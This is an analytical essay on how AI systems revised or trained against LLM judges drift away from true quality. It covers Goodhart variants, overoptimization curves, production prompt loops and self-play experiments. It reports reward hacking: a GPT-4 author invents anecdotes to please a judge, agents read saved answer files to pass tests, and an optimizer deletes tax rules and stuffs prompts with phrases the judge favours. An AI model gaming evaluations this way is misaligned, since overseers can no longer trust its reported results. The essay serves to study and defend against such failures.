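A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, which makes very large values more likely than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the judge's error is heavy-tailed. One of its models closely fits a loop with a pass mark: accept any draft whose score exceeds a threshold t, and raise t. The paper proves that if error is independent of quality, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as t grows, the accepted drafts' higher scores reflect only error, and their average quality falls back to that of an unselected draft.

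The reason is that when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error. Suppose one memo in 100 happens to use phrasing that the judge overrates by anywhere from 10 to 1,000 points, while true quality varies by a point or so. Among 500 memos, about five will have such an error. The memo with the largest error wins, and it will probably be of ordinary quality because its error is unrelated to its quality. If errors were normally distributed, a score that high would usually come from both some error and some above-average quality.

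*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows the opposite result, that raising the threshold raises average quality without limit if the error has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction and adds a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality. Score and quality are then negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher mark there predicts a worse draft.

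Which case applies has to be tested empirically. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict the score a human would give. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They took this as evidence that the error is light-tailed, but noted that their theorems on thresholds require error and quality to be independent, which they probably aren't in practice.

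An LLM judge that scores from 1 to 5 can't make an error of 1,000 points, which rules out the catastrophic result in its literal form. But with enough drafts, several will score 5, and best-of-n then amounts to picking among them at random, so its accuracy levels off at the share of 5s that are correct. Suppose 60% of drafts are correct, and the judge gives 10% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones a 5. The share of 5s that are correct is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08), or 43%, compared with 60% when picking at random from all the drafts. This can happen even if the judge scores correct drafts higher on average.

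Iyengar's data show a milder version of this. On mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models worked better than accept-or-reject judging. On the science questions, the answers chosen this way were right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers that a single judge had accepted.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These examples go wrong for different reasons, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give names to the main ones.

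*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse again, because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. The best-of-16 calculation is a standard example. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows the variances can discount the score, here by half. The discount gives the bank an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality, but halving every score doesn't change which draft wins. The heavy-tailed case is also regressional, since the proxy is still quality plus independent noise, but its consequences are far worse.

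In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a judge was tested on memos of two to six pages, and the longer ones were better. Its preference for length would have looked harmless, but it may not be harmless for a thirty-page memo. This kind of Goodhart is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

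*Causal* Goodhart involves intervening on a measure instead of selecting by it. Careful analysts tend to explain their adjustments to earnings and to get them right, so explanations are a fair sign of a sound memo. But adding an explanation in response to a judge's comments doesn't make the analysis more careful. The comments in the four-draft run led to this kind of change.

The last kind, *adversarial* Goodhart, needs another agent with different goals who exploits the proxy. The generator in the invented run had no such goals, but a borrower might exploit the proxy by learning which phrases the bank's judge rewards and using them in its application.

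### The curves of 2022 and what came after

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how a proxy diverges from a goal. The researchers worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to define true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, optimised outputs to score well on the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored those outputs.

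They tried two ways of optimising. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise its score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it has a formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

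Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they found that these curves fitted:

R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

R = d × (α′ − β′ × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and α′ determine the early gain, and β and β′ determine how strongly further optimisation reduces it. All four are fitted to data and depend on the reward model's size and training. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β), after which more drafts make the output worse while its score keeps rising.

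Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues attributed the α term largely to regressional Goodhart and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect to see adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and they warned against extrapolating to models that could produce them.

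The formula is fairly encouraging for a loop that only picks among drafts, because d grows slowly with the number of drafts. Sixteen drafts give d = 1.35 and 60,000 give d = 3.16, so nearly 4,000 times as many drafts only slightly more than doubles d. But in a redrafting loop, comments change what the generator writes, so the number of rounds can't simply replace n. The gold model is also a model, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

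Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, so the effect persists without an explicit judge in training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the effect also occurs in best-of-n when n is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance with standard best-of-n again rose and fell as n grew, but it kept improving when unfamiliar answers were scored more pessimistically.

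Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so optimising harder than the data can support brings no further gain and risks a loss. They tested how the result depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. The square-root-of-log curve fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for their smallest reward model. On either curve, adding data helps slowly. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%.

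## Has this been seen in loops that only revise text?

The curves Gao and colleagues measured don't directly show what happens to a memo over four or five rounds of redrafting. Some later studies come closer, using loops that keep the generator's weights fixed and revise a draft, a set of standing instructions or a store of past examples.

### One model writing and grading essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite college application essays in response to a judge's comments and marks. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind today's models, and each played both author and judge under different prompts. Both roles received the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style, and the judge also gave an overall mark out of 10. The loop started from 23 essays by real students and always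 ran for five rewrites.

The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays against the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. A second copy of the LLM judge also graded each essay. This "offline" judge worked like the judge in the loop, except that it wasn't shown earlier rounds and its marks weren't sent to the author.

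With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar marks. Over the rewrites, the judge's marks rose and then levelled off, while the human marks stalled and then fell at the last rewrite. The offline judge used the same model and rubric but saw only the essay, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. So a general preference for machine-written prose can't explain the gap between the in-loop judge and the humans.

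Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. GPT-3.5's marks drifted away from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and drifted further with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

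That result is a bit odd, because the mismatched settings give one role *more* history than the one-and-one setting, which did diverge. With only 23 essays per setting, there could also be a gap that didn't reach significance. Clearing the judge's context each round, as the essay on loop engineering recommended, looks like an easy precaution, but this experiment doesn't prove that it solves the problem.

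The drift was milder with GPT-4. Its marks were higher than the human marks in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose in the later ones. With GPT-3.5, human and machine marks kept rising together only on the grammar part of the rubric.

Pan and colleagues print one complete sequence for each model. These are the GPT-3.5 judge's marks on an essay about leading a school choral speaking team:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Grammar | Average |
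|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Rewrite 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Rewrite 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Rewrite 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Rewrite 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Rewrite 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |

After the first rewrite, the judge's feedback called for deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The second rewrite polished the opening and added two sentences stating that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership, and the depth mark rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite is identical to the second, but its average score is 0.6 lower, so small score changes between rounds mean very little. The last two rewrites mostly add more sentences about the student's leadership philosophy.

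The GPT-4 sequence is closer to the credit example. The original essay is general advice about happiness, and the judge twice asked for personal anecdotes. The author invented a lonely semester at college and, one round later, a best friend called Lisa who is a successful lawyer. The judge praised both anecdotes and raised the depth mark from 7 to 9 when the first appeared. The undocumented add-backs in draft 4 came about in much the same way.

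The human graders couldn't have caught the invention either, because each of them saw only one version. GPT-4 may therefore agree better with people partly because both favor a well-told story. Human marks measure how good an essay seems, which is a reasonable standard for essays but a poor one for credit memos. Experiments with a hidden answer key, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), can measure correctness directly.

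### Prompts tuned to a judge

A loop can also revise the generator's standing instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production. An LLM agent does a task, such as finding violations in a contract, and an evaluation scores the results. One model diagnoses the failures, another edits the agent's prompt, and the loop keeps the edit if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. In the mature system, checks in code can overrule an LLM reviewer's approval of an edit.

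Unlike a misleading sentence in a draft, which affects one document, a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later document, as Wahi (2026) points out in the follow-up paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. But people can read a prompt, compare it with the last version and restore the old one.

Wahi used ten sets of test cases, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. The compliance cases had three separate scores. A program compared the agent's classification with a human reviewer's decision and measured how much the passage the agent quoted overlapped with the reviewer's. An LLM judge then decided whether the agent's reasons were equivalent to the reviewer's.

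For that last score, the optimizer found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain stock phrases. It changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

Part of the 57-point rise may have come from correcting earlier mistakes rather than accepting more bad reasoning, since Wahi also reports that the judge had been failing sound explanations for lacking a canonical phrase. Either way, the operator couldn't tell from the rise whether the agent had become better at finding defects. Wahi doesn't give the number of cases behind the two rates. Each compliance set has at most 19 cases, and no single number of scored cases up to 19 could produce both percentages, so either the figures pool several sets or the number of scored cases changed.

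In another incident, the judge correctly applied a reference label that was wrong. A data pipeline marked a contract as compliant whenever it failed to find a particular string in the metadata. One contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly flagged the omission. Because the pipeline had labeled that contract compliant, the judge scored the flag as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its task.

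One failure came from an early prototype that tuned a judge instead of an agent. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 for every codebase. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop selected the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

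Suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.33 points on average, while a program that always outputs 3 is off by 0.67. The loop exploited a flaw in ordinary error-handling code, which nobody had thought of as part of the verifier.

Some agents cheated more directly. In early runs they could read files, and they found saved results containing the expected answers. Six sets of cases showed a 100% pass rate, which fell to between 35.3% and 88.9% when the files were removed. The cheating was discovered because the agents had passed a broken case in one set. That case required them to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, an answer they could not have reached by reading the text honestly.

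### Six attempts to fix the judge

The obvious remedy is a better judge. Wahi spent six rounds tuning the code-quality judge on 54 software directories and measured how often its rating exactly matched the reference:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
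| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The last change kept the rubric and only moved the judge's rationale before its score. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that gives its score first then writes a rationale to fit it. Writing the rationale first lets the analysis influence the score.

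The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. They correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 directories out of 54, so the first five rounds differ by at most two directories and the final round beats the baseline by three. Wahi says that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the improvement is probably real, but each figure comes from a single run. It is fair to conclude that rewriting the rubric didn't help here, but the results don't show that it can never help.

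The reference ratings are also uncertain, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated against their ratings labelled the other 39. The tuned judge matched the engineers' ratings on 12 (80%) of the 15 directories, which were also used to tune it. If those 12 are among its 28 matches overall, it matched the model's labels on only 16 (41%) of the other 39. The judge may have been overfitted to the 15, or the model's labels may be worse than the engineers', but the data can't show which.

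All of these results come from one author, Wahi, and from private systems whose agents and judges all belong to one model family. Most of the sets have fewer than 20 cases. Somebody noticed the incidents while doing other work, so they show that such failures occur in contract review, which is fairly close to credit work, but not how often.

The loops also produced gains. On the largest set, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 that the optimizer never saw. An LLM judge graded both groups, however. Holding back cases guards against memorising them, but the optimizer can still learn what the judge scores highly.

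### How much of a prompt's gain carries over

Lumer, Sen and colleagues published a much larger test of held-back cases in October 2026, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They tuned the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero. A correct answer's score depended on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims. LLM judges assessed relevance and support, while code handled simpler checks such as whether a page existed.

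The optimizer tried six new versions of the prompts and kept the one that scored best on 24 validation tasks. The score on those tasks rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with the validation tasks, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079, or about 40% as much. The smaller gain is statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers substituted a judge from another model family.

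Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on a small sample with a noisy judge. This is the optimizer's curse from best-of-n, applied to prompts. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers to the training questions, but that text earned no extra score even on those questions, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap.

They also varied the feedback. When the optimizer received one overall number instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the tuned prompts did worse than the original on new tasks. This complicates the idea that detailed comments help a loop exploit its judge. Here, detailed comments made the gains carry over, probably because they pointed to particular claims and the sources that should have supported them. A comment such as "the risk section needs more depth" doesn't give the generator a specific claim or source to check.

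*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for judges without answer keys. The judge compares the outputs of two prompts and comments on the weaker one, and another model then rewrites the losing prompt. On six of nine reasoning tasks, the loop did nearly as well without correct answers as with them. But the judge was GPT-5 and the model doing the tasks was the older GPT-4o, so the judge could often have worked out the answers itself. The final choice among prompts also appears to have used a validation set with known answers.

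In the same work, a separate LLM judge flagged 37% of the method's prompts for gaming the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them, and 86% of the prompts from a rival method, TextGrad. Because these rates also come from an LLM judge, the comparison between the methods is probably more reliable than either rate.

### When accepted work becomes an example

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that learn by storing their past work. They had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and save both the answers and the grades. They then compared the grades with the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had endorsed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish correctness the same way for all of them.

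In one store of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model had marked 144 as correct, and only 15 of those were. (This implies that it endorsed at least 45% of its wrong answers, well above the headline 31%, so the two figures presumably come from different samples.)

The researchers then had other models re-grade the stored answers, and lowered the scores of those the re-grader doubted. They measured success by the correlation between stored score and correctness (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship), which started at 0.22. Re-grading with GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32 and with GPT-5.4-mini to 0.25, but GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model, lowered it to 0.06. A majority vote of the three produced 0.21. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

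A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that a useful re-grader must track the truth and make errors unrelated to those already in the store. A stronger model may track the truth better and still overrate many of the same answers. However, lookup suits factual questions especially well, and a checker can't look up whether a particular manufacturer's strategy is sound.

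They also tested an agent that writes database queries, on 1,534 questions. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past cases, wrote a query, graded the result and stored it. The grader accepted 90% of correct queries and 76% of wrong ones, and 42% of the stored queries marked correct were wrong.

The researchers explain the 42% as a feedback loop in which bad examples cause new errors, which then become examples. Their model starts from the agent's 32% error rate when its retrieved examples were clean, and predicts 45% wrong with feedback and 28% without. But questions with clean examples may simply have been easier. The same agent with no memory at all was wrong on 47.6% of questions. If the grader treated that agent's queries the same way, the wrong share of accepted queries would be:

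0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 0.43

So the grader's leniency can explain the whole figure without any feedback. Asadolahi and colleagues did find that errors rose with the share of bad examples within each of three difficulty bands, but questions within a band can also differ in difficulty.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is stronger. The agent's accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, when the researchers used simple checks to flag suspicious queries, such as ones that failed to run or returned nothing, and marked them as untrustworthy. Self-graded memory still helped, but its many errors removed much of the possible benefit.

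### Which of these conditions a credit loop shares

None of these studies tested credit memos, but the invented loop shares its most important feature with the essay experiment. In both, the judge gives written feedback that the generator can satisfy by rewording or making things up. The credit judge can compare the memo with the application file, while the essay judge had no record of the student's life. That helps only if the credit judge checks every figure and claim against the file.

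The designer chooses whether the generator and judge share a history. A bank that runs both on the same model in one long conversation recreates the setting in which GPT-3.5's marks drifted furthest. It can avoid that setting by showing a fresh judge only the file and the latest draft, although the generator still sees all the comments.

The production failures become relevant once the bank tunes its prompts on the judge's scores. Credit writing has plenty of stock vocabulary to imitate, such as "within risk appetite" and "normalised earnings", and a mistake in the coded version of the bank's policy could act like the inverted tax label. Banks also tend to have few carefully reviewed memos to test on. Suppose the bank tries seven equally good prompts on 24 memos each, with a true acceptance rate of 66%. The standard error of each measured rate is:

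√(0.66 × 0.34 / 24) = 0.097

The best of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt would appear about 13 points better than it is. If all seven prompts are scored on the same 24 memos, the overestimate is somewhat smaller, because part of the variation is common to all seven scores.

A store of accepted memos would recreate the memory problem even without feedback, because memos the judge wrongly accepted would be in it from the start. They would make up the largest share of the memos on hard files, where an analyst would most want a precedent.

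## How far can approval and correctness separate, and does a better judge help?

Measuring how far approval can exceed correctness requires a task with known answers, so the most thorough experiment uses school mathematics instead of memos or essays. Zhou trained a model against a reference-free judge and checked the results against an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

### Training against a judge, with a hidden answer key

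The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, as both generator and judge. The questions came from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Each round of the loop, known as self-play, had four steps:

1. The model answered 128 training questions four times each, giving only a final answer and a short trace of its working. The format kept it from reasoning at length first.
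2. The same model, under a judge's prompt, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
3. For each question, the program paired an answer that the judge had accepted with one that it had rejected.
4. A training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the model's weights, making answers like the accepted one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely.

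The updated model then went through a second round. Reasoning was deliberately suppressed to keep accuracy near 20% on problems the model can mostly solve when it reasons, which left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject.

On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The gap between the two rates reached 74 points, close to the maximum of about 80 possible at that accuracy.

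The judge also got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the run for which Zhou gives full figures, it initially accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, a TPR/FPR ratio of 1.48, and about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct. After self-play it accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, and only about 21% of accepted answers were correct. A bank whose judge had declined this much would get almost no help from it in screening out wrong credit assessments.

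The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might simply have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. When self-play ran for five rounds instead of two, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

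The most informative control kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers for matching the key. Accuracy then rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1. In the matching runs with the judge as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't move. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from DPO. (The 3-point gain is also a reminder that even a perfect reward taught this generator very little.)

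### Where the gap was large, small or absent

Most loops that write documents don't train anything, so another of Zhou's experiments is closer to them. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this time allowed to reason, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and best-of-n selection kept one that the judge accepted. Hidden unit tests checked which programs worked. Going from one program per problem to 16 raised the judge's approval rate from roughly 47% to 88%, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between approval and correctness grew from 20 points to 59.

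Retrying alone would explain some of this. But if every problem had been equally hard, over 40% of the chosen programs should have worked, given the judge's measured error rates. Only 29% did, which suggests that on the hard problems, selection mostly picked wrong programs that the judge approved.

The gap between approval and correctness depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. With the same programs and a Llama model as judge, the gap was −11 points under a strict instruction and +72 under a lenient one. The approval rate a bank reports from its judge therefore partly reflects the prompt's wording.

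In other settings the gap was small. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a variant of the mathematics questions, and self-play produced a gap of 9 points. On a set of factual questions where accuracy was 89%, the gap was −4 points, so the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. In the 84% setting, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, and the gap was small mainly because the model gave few wrong answers.

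Self-play didn't always inflate approval. Zhou repeated the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three of them, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points from a base of 65%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell by 1 and 5 points. The three inflated runs also produced longer answers, whereas Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so a monitor that checked for only one of these changes would have missed the other.

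These results all come from a single-author preprint whose largest model has 14 billion parameters. Most of the recent papers on repairing judges are preprints too. A current frontier model would solve grade-school problems almost without error, so a bank using one shouldn't expect a 74-point gap. The result matters for work hard enough that the generator is often wrong, and nobody has measured how much credit work is like that.

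### Larger judges, other families and panels

The obvious response is to buy a better judge. Zhou took the answers from the main experiment, before and after self-play, and had other judges score them. None of these judges had played any part in the training. The last two columns, computed from the published rates, show how much each judge multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | TPR/FPR, before | After |
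|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% | 1.71 | 1.16 |

The larger judge performed best, but a multiplier of 1.22 raises accuracy only from 20% to about 23%. The other judges also missed most of the errors that the small judge missed.

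Changing the judge during training helped more. The gap after self-play was 40 points when a Llama judge supplied the reward for a Qwen generator, compared with 61 on the same questions when the generator judged itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar partial benefit from judges that reason before giving a verdict. It compared generators trained against small reasoning and non-reasoning judges, using a much larger model to define true quality. Generators trained with a reasoning judge reached a higher peak and then declined, but by less than the others.

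Even when three judges had to approve an answer unanimously, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. The 55% in the table comes from the run most favourable to the panel. When Zhou made the panel's verdict the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the generator had apparently learned something that worked on judges in general.

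An invented example shows why the votes aren't independent. Suppose half of all wrong memos are clumsy and each judge accepts 20% of those, while the other half are polished and each judge accepts 80%. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong memos. If the three judges' votes were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong memos. Instead, all three accept 0.8% of the clumsy ones and 51% of the polished ones, or 26% overall. If the loop then learns to write only polished memos, the panel accepts 51% of the wrong ones, although no judge has changed.

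Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept a draft the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any panel whose voting rule never counts an extra approval against a draft. Raising the required majority can make the panel stricter, but the panel still responds only to plausibility. The proof doesn't apply to a judge that checks something else.

Frontier judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

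effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help, since frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models. A panel of six frontier and five small open models was worth 3.8 independent judges, because strong and weak models make different mistakes. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on that dataset, slightly less than the 93.3% from the three frontier judges alone.

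An earlier generation of models gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, where independent voting would predict 99.99%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

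Researchers still use unanimous panels, sometimes because they have nothing better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a training judge with three frontier models that must all agree, and describes the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. That description seems right, because such an audit will find errors that only the training judge misses, but any error that all four models miss will look like an improvement.

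### Telling the judge to recompute, or making it commit

A simpler repair is to tell the judge to do the calculation itself. Zhou's ordinary prompt already asked the judge to solve the problem independently. A stricter prompt told it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers after self-play, compared with 89% under the ordinary prompt. Part of the reason may be that the reply format put the score before the explanation. Wahi reversed that order in the one prompt change that improved the code-quality judge.

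Instructions can change which source a judge relies on without making it better at telling real problems from false ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had judges check documents using a supplied record that was sometimes incomplete. When told that the record might be wrong, three of the four judges went back to the documents and again caught problems they had been missing, but their false alarms also returned. They had switched from one source to the other instead of weighing both. The test used only 24 pairs and one version of the warning.

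The repair that worked required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the draft, which it could still see, and to accept the draft only if the two matched. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in a subset of this size. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. Hiding the draft altogether worked equally well on the full test set, where the judge accepted 1.0–1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

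Zhou explains this with a simple bound. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong draft only if it makes the same mistake, so:

FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's own accuracy)

The judge solves these problems 93% of the time, so if it worked independently, its false positive rate should be at most 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute had a rate of 72%, so it can't have been working independently, and any answer it computed must have followed the draft.

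Zhou concludes that the judge's independence from the draft is the decisive variable. That may be a little strong, because the conditions differed in other ways. Under commitment, the verdict depends on whether two answers match rather than on the judge's opinion of the draft. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems blind could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the improvement could have come from the longer reasoning.

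Judges can anchor on earlier scores as well as on the draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing earlier scores compromises a judge's independence, and notes that such judges often control refinement loops. On this evidence, showing a judge the previous round's scores would add another source of dependence, even if the judge commits to an answer about the work.

Commitment also depends on the judge being able to do the task. Suppose the judge solves a fraction a of the problems, equally often whether or not the draft is right, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a fraction c of the time. Then:

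TPR / FPR = a / ((1 − a) × c)

Zhou's figures imply that c is about 0.17. With a = 0.93, the ratio is then about 78. If a falls to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the judge rejects 70% of correct drafts. If the generator and the judge also share misconceptions, so that c rises to 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.7 and the accepted drafts are less accurate than unchecked ones.

The coding experiment shows this threshold. A program has no single correct text, so the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm and compared each candidate program with it. With 16 programs per problem, commitment reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. It raised the smallest judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters brought no further improvement. Commitment removed nearly all false approvals for answers that software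 can match exactly, but only about 40% of the gap for work that can take many forms.

When the blind-solving judge supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Commitment prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat. The setup is also somewhat artificial, because the judge is right 93% of the time and the generator only 20%. Outside an experiment, it would make more sense to use the judge's answers. The more relevant case for a bank is a judge and generator of about equal ability, where the shared mistakes in c matter much more.

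### Which flaws does optimisation find?

A judge can have many flaws that never cause trouble. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which ones a generator will exploit first, using a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the generator produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Suppose a credit judge approves 90% of memos that have a certain rare defect and 40% of memos that have undocumented add-backs. The rare defect appears in one draft in 1,000, and the add-backs appear in one in 20. Over 1,000 drafts, the judge wrongly approves about one memo with the rare defect and 20 with the add-backs. An auditor who looked only at the judge's error rates would mistakenly work on the rare defect first.

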